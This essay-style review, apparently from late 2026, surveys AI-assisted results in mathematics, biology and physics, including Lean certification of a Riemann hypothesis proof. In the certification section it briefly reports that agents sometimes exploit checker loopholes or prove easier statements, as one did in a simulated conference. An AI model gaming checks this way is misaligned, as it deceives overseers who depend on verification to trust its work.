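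The dispute is still open, and most of these experiments used small models and short training runs, so they may not describe the leading systems. The outcome also matters less for the human ceiling than it may seem, because the original model's abilities can exceed those shown in its human examples. If the original model produces a new proof once in 10,000 attempts, it has already gone beyond those examples, and training that makes such proofs common would be very valuable even if it added nothing else.

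Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 100-step argument about once in 38,000 attempts, but at 99.9 percent per step it succeeds 90 percent of the time. *h1* (2025) found something similar in models trained on increasingly long chains of school mathematics problems. These models stayed well ahead of the original model even when each had 128 attempts.

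### The "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton argue much more broadly that imitation probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields, and that the supply of useful human data is running out. They expect future systems to learn mostly from experience, meaning data that the systems generate by acting in the world over months or years.

Silver and Sutton are especially critical of rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action without seeing its results. An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted supplies a "grounded" reward. A system trained on prejudgement cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate, and they call the resulting ceiling "impenetrable". They share Genewein and colleagues' worry that a system trained on human text may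 stay within human concepts, and they think it would have to test its assumptions by experiment, as people did, to get further.

This is a forecast and a research program, and its authors have spent their careers on reinforcement learning. Their diagnosis of prejudgement is persuasive, but the replacement they propose is less developed. They suggest that a network could select and combine measurements, such as heart rate and hours of sleep, to suit a user's goal. *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain how to choose the measurements or what to do when two of them conflict. If people have to settle these questions, human judgment returns at a higher level. Their own example, AlphaProof, also began with human proofs, so experience may add to human data rather than replace it.

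### Where the human ceiling is real

Learning from human examples does hold machines to the human level where human opinion or human example is the only test of success, as with an essay, a philosophical argument or the look of a poster. This fits the finding that models remain weak in judgment and taste.

A model that learns from human examples can surpass the people who supply them. Averaging removes individual mistakes, and the model can draw on many people's knowledge. People can also often recognize better work than they can produce. Many readers, for example, can recognize a good novel but couldn't write one. A model trained on people's ratings can therefore improve until the raters can no longer tell better from worse. Beyond that point, the ratings are noise or reward whatever impresses the raters.

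Experts can also be wrong as a group. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until evidence from the sea floor convinced them in the 1960s. Training a model in 1930 to win geologists' approval would have made it less likely to propose continental drift. Rewards based on measurements of the sea floor could have made it more likely to do so, but nobody had made those measurements yet. Checks like these can be slow or expensive, which is a practical obstacle to using them in training.

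The human ceiling therefore comes from certain ways of training and isn't a barrier in principle. How much it matters depends on how many questions have answers we can test without relying on human opinion. Some questions may have no such answer. If two jokes differ only in how funny people find them, it is hard to say what it would mean for a machine to judge them better than people do.

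## Have machines gone beyond people in mathematical discovery?

Open problems in mathematics are an unusually clean test of discovery, because there are no known answers to leak and a checker such as Lean can confirm a solution. AI systems began to solve famous open problems in May 2026, and by the end of November they had solved dozens.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid with unit spacing make 12 such pairs, and a large square grid makes nearly 2*n*. Choosing a different spacing for the grid can give slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any positive number ε, however small, the number of pairs stays below *n* to the power 1 + ε once *n* is large enough.

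On May 20, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved this. The disproof was the first historically significant proof from an AI model, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Related techniques led to solutions to other important problems within days, and human mathematicians substantially improved the original result within weeks.

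### Navier-Stokes

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. Otherwise, a flow could "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as its speed, grows without limit in a finite time.

On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid flow can blow up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents found it under the direction of the company's mathematicians. Shepherd (2026) describes the search in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*. Groups of agents tried different versions of the problem. OpenAI fed the search an intermediate result about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, and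 its coding agent Codex combined insights from different groups. The agents had a proposed solution after 88 hours and a checked Lean proof 17 hours later.

Two mathematicians were already close: Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had just shown that solutions to several fluid equations, including Euler's, can blow up when a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. They too had used AI, but they were extending an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. As the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains, the approach starts with a flow and adds a small, localized correction that varies much more rapidly in space. The original flow amplifies this correction exponentially until the correction dominates, and then one adds an even finer correction, and so on.

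Alpöge and Buckmaster had to publish much earlier than planned. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether their private sessions with Codex had informed OpenAI's work. He also accepted that something major had happened. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes him calling it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that a Navier-Stokes flow can blow up with no outside force, which is a stronger result than OpenAI's. They again relied heavily on AI.

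*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's written proof does not correspond to the Lean proof. The Lean proof is enough to establish the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

### OpenAI's release of October 6

Four weeks later OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, collected the figures that one needs to judge such a release. As of October 10 they were:

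| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Major open problems given to the model | About 4,000 | |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% of those given |
| Fully solved | About 234 | 63% of results |
| Solved only in special cases | About 100 | 27% of results |
| With a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 42% of results |
| Proofs repaired after release | 14 | |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 | |

The model therefore fully solved about 6 percent of the problems. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 percent, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the choice of problems. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complained that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems. OpenAI also published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

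The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000, not counting failed attempts. If every failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. A mathematician earns about that much in a few months, and nobody expects to solve a major open problem in that time.

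Some of these problems were central to their fields. Xiaolei Wu looked at the group theory section and found "almost all the major open problems in my field". Another result concerns what computers can do. It shows that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. The model had thus proved a barrier in principle that also applies to itself. (The proof depends on two other new results from the same release.)

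The most surprising result was about prime numbers. The zeta function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

extended to complex numbers *s* for which the sum itself makes no sense. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, its zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1, and their positions determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every one of these zeros has real part exactly 1/2. Before October, nobody could exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width next to the edges. OpenAI's model proved that there are none with real part above 7/8, and by symmetry there are none below 1/8.

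This limits how much the number of primes below *x* can differ from the predicted number. The new limit is roughly *x* to the power 7/8, which is 10²¹ when *x* is 10²⁴. The Riemann hypothesis implies a limit of roughly the square root of *x*, which is 10¹² for the same *x*. OpenAI did not get this result from its standard procedure, so it probably cost far more than average.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

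On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The work had taken about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16. It began when he recognized that one of OpenAI's new arguments contained a weak version of a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov had introduced decades earlier.

Stepanov's method proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems by limiting how many points a curve can have. In outline, one constructs a polynomial that has a zero repeated *m* times at every point of the curve. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repetitions, so the curve has at most *d*/*m* points. If the degree is 1,000 and each zero repeats 50 times, the limit is 20 points, compared with 1,000 if the zeros were not repeated.

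A repeated zero is one where the derivative is also zero, but ordinary whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so nobody knew what repetition could mean for them. Alpöge thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), Claude then proposed the decisive step, which was to imitate repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* links, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand. Alpöge was outside his specialty by this point and has written that Claude moved far ahead of him.

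*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how the rest of the argument fits together:

1. The chains of theta lifts yield an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. The limit is only slightly larger than √*x*, and it holds throughout ranges of *x* that start as late as one likes.
2. A zero with real part above 1/2 would have a detectable effect on these sums, and the limit is too strict to allow it. So no such zero exists.
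3. The zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2. Since there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

The same method proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37, ...

### How mathematicians certified the proof

Alpöge published no conventional paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody could read through. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean proof. Volunteers worked through them in a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the answers:

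1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained identical output.
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not an easier one under the same name? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
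4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker? Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The last two questions matter most when the prover is a machine, because agents sometimes exploit such loopholes, as one did in Genewein and colleagues' simulated conference.

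Andrew Sutherland published further checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. On November 21, the two communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, although nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain it from beginning to end.

### The human-written proof

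A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil (2026), the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted what seemed to be a second proof in *Hurried Announcement*. The 940-page draft was by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the generalized Riemann hypothesis for about 12 years without AI. Vakil's Stanford colleague Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months, and the two had planned to give Masullo a year to polish it before announcing anything.

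Mathematicians reading the draft with the help of AI reported problems within about eight hours. A Chinese news report, 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), lists a key calculation that may be wrong, an inference that does not hold, and a placeholder where the central theorem and its proof should be. Masullo said the draft was not ready to circulate and that he knew it contained many errors. As of November 25, Conrad said it was undergoing major revision.

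In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), says he thinks Vakil should not have posted it. He had heard of similar claims by Masullo since about 2017 and had doubted them. A correct human proof may still emerge, but for now the only proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the one Alpöge found with Claude.

### VP ≠ VNP

Three days later AI settled a central question in the theory of computation. A two-by-two grid of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below them has determinant *ad* − *bc* and permanent *ad* + *bc*. For an *n*-by-*n* grid, both are sums of *n*! products, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products when *n* is 20. The determinant adds some products and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all.

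The minus signs in the determinant make a shortcut possible, so a computer needs only about *n*³ steps. The statement VP ≠ VNP, open since the late 1970s, implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. Scott Aaronson reported in the November blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, with Lean versions, on November 23. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

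Trying many examples can't prove such a theorem, because a proof must rule out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of.

### Counting the results

Individual successes don't show how common success is. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Mentions measure attention, not difficulty, but ranking by them makes it harder to pick out obscure problems that happen to suit machines.

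Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems shows a similar pattern. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counted about three solutions a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them made with AI, and 13 in 2026, all made with AI.

djbinder found no sign that AI relies on counterexamples, which are often easy to check and can sometimes be found by trying many candidates. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, they made up 78 of the 372 results, or 21 percent. One example is the counterexample with which Alpöge, working with Claude, disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July. The conjecture is that if a certain determinant computed from a set of polynomials is a nonzero constant, then one can always recover the inputs from the outputs. To check a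 counterexample, one computes the determinant and confirms that two different inputs give the same output.

### Are machines faster?

Machines are much faster than people in elapsed time. They took 88 hours for Navier-Stokes and about three hours for a typical October result.

The comparison is less lopsided if one counts labor. If all 10,000 agents worked for the whole 88 hours, they spent 880,000 hours on Navier-Stokes, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. Claude succeeded at the Riemann hypothesis in six weeks, but it used theories that mathematicians had built over much of the 167 years the problem was open. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that Claude's argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

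### Have they solved what people could not?

Machines have solved problems that people had tried and failed to solve. One could object that in some cases few people had tried very hard, but nobody could say this about the Riemann hypothesis. These results also refute Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, at least as they worded it, that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data.

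The machines' share of the credit is harder to judge, because people contributed much more to some results than to others. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered Claude for weeks, whereas most of the October results came from a single prompt. Calegari thinks Alpöge may be better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI, but does not know how much of this comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power. Nobody has compared his results with what the same model produces when other number theorists use it, or when it works without one.

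The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone, though OpenAI still chose the problems. The model produced no result on about 91 percent of the problems it received, so machines are still far from solving everything.

Credit has become a bitter subject. Wilton objected that OpenAI named no authors on its October papers, and said this implies that "mathematics is no longer a human endeavour". Wilton also objected that OpenAI's models had learned to reason from work that mathematicians gave away. A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release because "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compared this complaint to asking the mathematician Ramanujan who had requested his identities. Calegari thinks some of today's disputes over credit will come to seem strange.

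### Are the ideas new?

In the most demanding sense, going "beyond people" means using ideas that people would not have had. Mathematicians disagree about whether machines have done this, sometimes over the same proof.

In July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* judged that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques, and that developing a new theory from scratch would be a significant step forward. Several later results also applied known techniques. The October paper on the zeta function introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one reader who summed up its originality as "nothing much". Tao (2026) points out in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster's November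 proof for Navier-Stokes follows one of the routes experts had expected to work. That route is to build an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby.

Other mathematicians were astonished. Tim Santens had thought of the zeta function result as "complete science fiction". Calegari said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without proving the whole Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson expects that once people understand the "clever new ideas" in the October papers, they will be able to do all sorts of new things with them.

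Roman Sauer's reaction is the most informative, because the October papers used Sauer's work. Sauer's favorite trick is to replace a geometric shape with a certain object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. OpenAI's solutions to two problems, which in Sauer's view are almost completely unrelated, used the trick and two papers based on it. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". The trick was not new, but nobody, including Sauer, had thought of using it on these problems.

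Combining known ideas counts as discovery, and much human originality is of this kind, as when Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. No one can know whether people would have had these ideas without machines. They had years to combine the ingredients and did not, but they quickly understood and improved the solution to the unit distance problem, so that idea was hardly beyond them.

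Claude's chain of theta lifts is the best candidate for an idea that people would not have had. Mathematicians already knew about theta lifts and Stepanov's method, but using a chain of a thousand lifts in place of a repeated zero is a strange thing to try, and it surprised an expert who had prepared for this problem since he was a student. Mathematicians can't judge how original the idea is until they understand the proof, however. Alpöge expects them to find a far simpler version, which might make the step look inevitable or unnecessary.

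No one has yet identified a new theory in any of these proofs comparable to those number theorists built over the last century. People had also posed all the problems. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician who responded in October, pointed out that deciding "what the good conjectures should be in the first place" is part of a mathematician's job.

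## Does the success in mathematics extend to experiments and new concepts?

Mathematicians can check a formal proof quickly, cheaply and with near certainty. Volunteers needed only a day to certify 17 million lines of Lean code that nobody had read. A chemist who thinks a molecule might treat a disease has no comparable test and may wait years for a clinical trial that still leaves doubt. Machines could therefore excel at discovery in mathematics but be much less capable of it in other fields.

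Finding a true hypothesis can cost far more when each check requires an experiment. As an invented example, suppose a system proposes hypotheses for $1 each and one in 1,000 is true. If each check costs a cent, finding a true hypothesis costs about $1,010 on average. If each check is a $10,000 experiment, it costs about $10 million. Checks can also be unreliable. An experiment that always confirms true hypotheses, but also confirms 5 percent of false ones, would confirm about 51 of the 1,000, and only one of those would be true.

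Better hypotheses can make up for a poor check. If one hypothesis in ten were true, the expensive experiments would cost about $100,000 per success, and 69 percent of the confirmed hypotheses would be true.

Discovery involves choosing a question, proposing an answer, testing it and judging whether the result matters. In the mathematical successes, people had chosen the questions long before and already agreed that the answers would matter.

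### Has the rate of discovery risen?

In August 2026 METR looked for signs that public discoveries were arriving faster. Its note, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, compares the rates before and after January 2026, whether or not anyone credited AI. (AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.)

The sharpest acceleration was in finding software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers might exploit:

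| Software | Reported in all of 2025 | Reported in 2026, up to the date shown | Annual pace compared with 2025 | 2026 reports marked as involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) | About 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) | About 11 times | At least 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | About 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | About 2.5 times | 26 |

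Many of the newly found vulnerabilities are minor. Of the 15 cURL vulnerabilities marked as involving AI, 12 had a low severity rating. Across all software, the number of newly reported vulnerabilities rose 45 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10 percent. Exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so that gap may narrow.

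METR saw some acceleration in mathematics but found it hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, though more papers don't necessarily contain more discoveries. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, which METR called weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger now that AI has helped solve two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven when METR wrote.

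In optimization, where the aim is to do a fixed task faster or better, METR found no clear acceleration of progress in any of seven areas. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made the program 0.6 percent faster. An AI system cut the record time for training a network to recognize a standard set of small images by about 23 percent, but people had made improvements of that size before.

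This is awkward for anyone who thinks cheap checking explains everything. Stockfish has an excellent check, since a computer plays each new version 20,000 times against the same opponent. METR suggests four other explanations:

- People may simply have spent more on looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them.
- Some problems may be harder for language models than others.
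- Companies may keep some discoveries secret, especially ways to make AI more efficient.
- Poor data may hide an acceleration in some areas.

I think it also matters how hard people had already worked on the problem. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude sped up more than 30 open-source biology programs in just under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average. The people who wrote them were mostly trying to do biology, and probably few had tuned their code as relentlessly as Stockfish's developers tune theirs. If so, AI may speed up optimization a great deal where easy improvements remain, but very little where people have already found them.

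METR's method is of limited use for studying experimental science. According to the note, fields that measure progress with a single number are usually ones where results are easy to check, and nobody can plot the progress of biology on one line. For biology and physics, individual cases are more informative.

### An enzyme system that Claude noticed

On September 23, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the system to CRISPR. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA and later turned it into a gene-editing tool.

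Biologists already use software to search huge DNA databases. But Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that such software sorts its results by features people chose in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to list. An expert might spot them, but no expert can read billions of sequences.

To find out whether language models could do this reading, the team had Claude agents survey reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, across 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 950. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study.

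One of the top candidates was a family of enzymes from unusually large viruses. An agent looking directly at the DNA near the gene for one of these enzymes noticed a series of repeating units, each about 200 letters long, though no one had told it to look for repeats. Yoon and colleagues traced this behavior to specific signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. They also found that the repeats are highly active when the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria and appear as separate units. This suggests that a set of different RNA molecules directs the enzyme.

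Nobody yet knows what the system does (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). The comparison with CRISPR therefore refers only to how the DNA looks, and it's too early to say whether the system will be useful. Human scientists, rather than the agents, did all the physical work in Anthropic's laboratory.

Even whether the finding counts as a "discovery" is disputed. A biologist in Copenhagen says his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. If he is right, the enzymes were not entirely new to human knowledge, though the agents could still have found them independently. Finding them independently would be good evidence of ability, since the agents would have picked out of an enormous database something that specialists also considered worth years of work. It would be weaker evidence that machines find things people would miss.

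### From a proposed molecule to a patient

Rentosertib, an experimental drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has got further in testing. AI software from the company Insilico Medicine identified an enzyme to target and generated possible molecules to block it, and chemists made and tested some of them. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could exhale rose by an average of 98 milliliters among those on the highest dose and fell by an average of about 20 milliliters among those on the placebo.

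This result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, so larger and longer trials are needed to confirm it. Insilico took about 18 months to go from a target to a molecule, and then about four more years to reach these published results. Even if AI had proposed the molecule in an afternoon, the whole process would have been only about a quarter shorter.

Laboratory tests of proteins are much quicker. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes an enzyme that Doudna's team designed with an AI platform. The enzyme belongs to a known family of DNA-cutting proteins but does not occur in nature, and experiments showed that it can bind to and cut DNA. Anthropic is also co-sponsoring a protein design competition that will pay for laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs. When a laboratory can test thousands of proposals at once,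 biology begins to look more like mathematics, although checking is slower and less certain. It is still far easier to test whether a protein binds to its target than whether it cures a disease.

### A calculation in physics, and a theory

Physics contains both kinds of problem. In 2026 the physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to do a calculation in a simplified relative of the theories that describe elementary particles. Physicists calculate how particles scatter by adding a series of corrections, and each further level, called a loop, is much harder than the last. Von Hippel asked for nine loops, and Claude delivered the result within a month. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that he chose a problem that physicists knew how to solve in principle but found too laborious. He thought new ideas were a poor test, because nobody knows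 how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it.

A quantum theory of gravity would need new ideas. Einstein's general relativity treats gravity as the curvature of space and time, and physicists have tried for about a century to reconcile it with quantum theory. The standard method starts with a fixed background of space and time and adds corrections to it, but some of the corrections are infinite.

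On November 25, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, released a proposed solution, according to *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026). In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), he considers a causal diamond, the region that signals from one event can reach in time to affect a later event. He solves some of Einstein's equations on the boundary of this region, then turns the remaining quantities into quantum ones without assuming a fixed background.

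He argues that gravity itself then removes the infinities. A simple integral shows how a quantity can be finite even though its series of corrections is not:

∫₀^∞ e^(−*gx*) d*x* = 1/*g*, for positive *g*.

If one expands the exponential *e*^(−*gx*) as 1 − *gx* + *g*²*x*²/2 − … and integrates each term separately, every term is infinite. Chandrasekaran claims that something similar happens when physicists expand gravity in powers of its strength. He also argues that a causal diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states. From this he recovers the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole.

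Chandrasekaran writes that he developed several of the calculations and proofs in "back and forth collaboration" with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens (short pieces of text). He doesn't say which calculations and proofs these were. He also lists unfinished work, including a calculation of how two gravitons (the quantum particles of gravity) scatter off each other, which he calls an important test.

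### What physicists dispute

Within days, Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, challenged the claim about finitely many states. Chandrasekaran limits the diamond's size by capping the reading of a kind of gravitational clock. Mogni shows that in a simplified version of the theory, the lowest possible reading rises without bound as one describes the boundary in finer detail. Eventually it exceeds the cap, leaving no states to count. It is not yet known whether this also happens in the full theory.

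Mogni's other objection is that the counting argument relies on sums over states that might be infinite. In the simplest such sum, each independent state contributes at least some fixed positive amount *c* and at most 1. If there are *d* states, the total *W* satisfies

*cd* ≤ *W* ≤ *d*,

so *W* is finite only if *d* is finite. Anyone who assumes that *W* is finite has already assumed the conclusion. Mogni does not prove that the conclusion is false, and suggests several ways to supply the missing step.

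In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, the physicist Oppenheim (2026) independently makes a similar complaint about circularity. He also had Claude agents list the known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against them. The agents listed 21 obstacles and judged that the paper solves a minor one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim knows the subject well enough to trust the overall verdict, but says he did not check every detail.

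张 (2026) collects other reactions in *AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议*. The mathematician Peter Woit sees no real progress, while the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri sees some but doubts that such a paper would have attracted this much attention before AI.

I think the critics have shown that the central claim is unproved, so the paper can't yet count as a discovery. Oppenheim notes that physics has nothing like Lean, and even a flawless formal proof would establish only that the theory is consistent. To learn whether it describes nature, physicists would need a prediction they could measure, and the effects of quantum gravity are usually far too small for any existing instrument to detect.

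### Which parts of discovery can AI do?

The three most ambitious cases divide the work in similar ways:

| Case | Choosing the question | Proposing an answer | Testing it | Judging its importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral enzymes | People chose the enzyme family, and agents chose the candidates | Claude noticed the repeats | People, in a laboratory | Unclear until someone finds the function |
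| Rentosertib | People chose the disease | AI software suggested the target and molecules | Chemists, doctors and patients | Depends on larger trials |
| Quantum gravity | A physicist | The physicist and GPT-6 Astra, in unknown shares | Other physicists, partly with AI | Disputed |

AI is strongest at proposing answers, and it increasingly helps to check arguments and calculations. Physical tests still depend on people. Machines also choose questions within limits that people set, as when the agents picked 20 of 3,500 systems for a closer look. There is less evidence that they can identify which large questions are worth asking. Epoch AI found that models tend to miss the key results of their own research, which suggests that they are still poor judges of importance.

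That weakness may be hard to train away, because an idea's importance often takes a long time to become clear. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900.

### Can machines invent new concepts?

A common objection is that AI solves problems only within concepts people have already invented, and the cases above largely fit this description. Claude found a new kind of enzyme system, but biologists already had the concepts of an enzyme and a repeat. Chandrasekaran's paper belongs to a decades-old research program, and Oppenheim says only that AI may "one day soon" produce approaches of its own.

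Unlike solving a problem, inventing a concept has no obvious moment of success. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that a definition is worth having. People value a concept like energy because it makes many problems easier, including ones its inventors didn't have in mind. Developers could try to reward useful concepts, for example by measuring whether a new definition shortens many proofs or improves predictions on fresh data. But someone would have to choose the proofs and data, and the full benefit might take decades to appear.

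Chess shows that a machine can form concepts that human experts lack, and that people can sometimes learn them. Lisa Schut and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind, searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns that it used but that were missing from human games. They taught some of these patterns to four top grandmasters by showing them example positions with AlphaZero's moves. All four did better on new positions involving the same patterns. But physicists don't have a perfect simulator of the physical world to practice in, as AlphaZero did for chess.

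### Hassabis's test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a more demanding test, which is to train a model only on what people knew in about 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Genewein and colleagues' thought experiment about the abstraction barrier is similar, but their model starts with only the science from before Newton.

A model trained up to 1911 would have most of the ideas needed for general relativity. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and nineteenth-century mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. The model could also check its answer against Mercury's orbit, which slowly rotates, about 43 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's theory could explain. General relativity accounts for the full difference.

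But that check would not have been enough, because in 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall found that changing the 2 in Newton's inverse-square law to about 2.00000016 also explained Mercury's orbit. To choose general relativity in 1915, a model would have had to give weight to how much the theory explained with so few arbitrary assumptions. Evidence that starlight bends by the predicted amount came only in 1919.

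Researchers have tried easier versions of the test, with mixed results. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 years of data about the motion of the sun, planets and moons. A program that searches for simple formulas then recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the network. But the researchers had helped considerably by building Newton's other laws of motion into the network.

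In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network without such help on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict forces and searched for a formula that matched its output. The formula made no physical sense and was different for each sample of solar systems, so the network had not found the simple concept that explains all the orbits. Together the experiments suggest that accurate prediction does not automatically produce the right concept, but that suitable inductive biases can make it much easier to find.

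The full test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, and a single footnote written after 1911 could reveal the answer. Researchers could also hint at it through the questions they choose. Failure would be hard to interpret, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. But success without hints would be very strong evidence that a machine can form a deep new concept.

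### Does discovery require a life?

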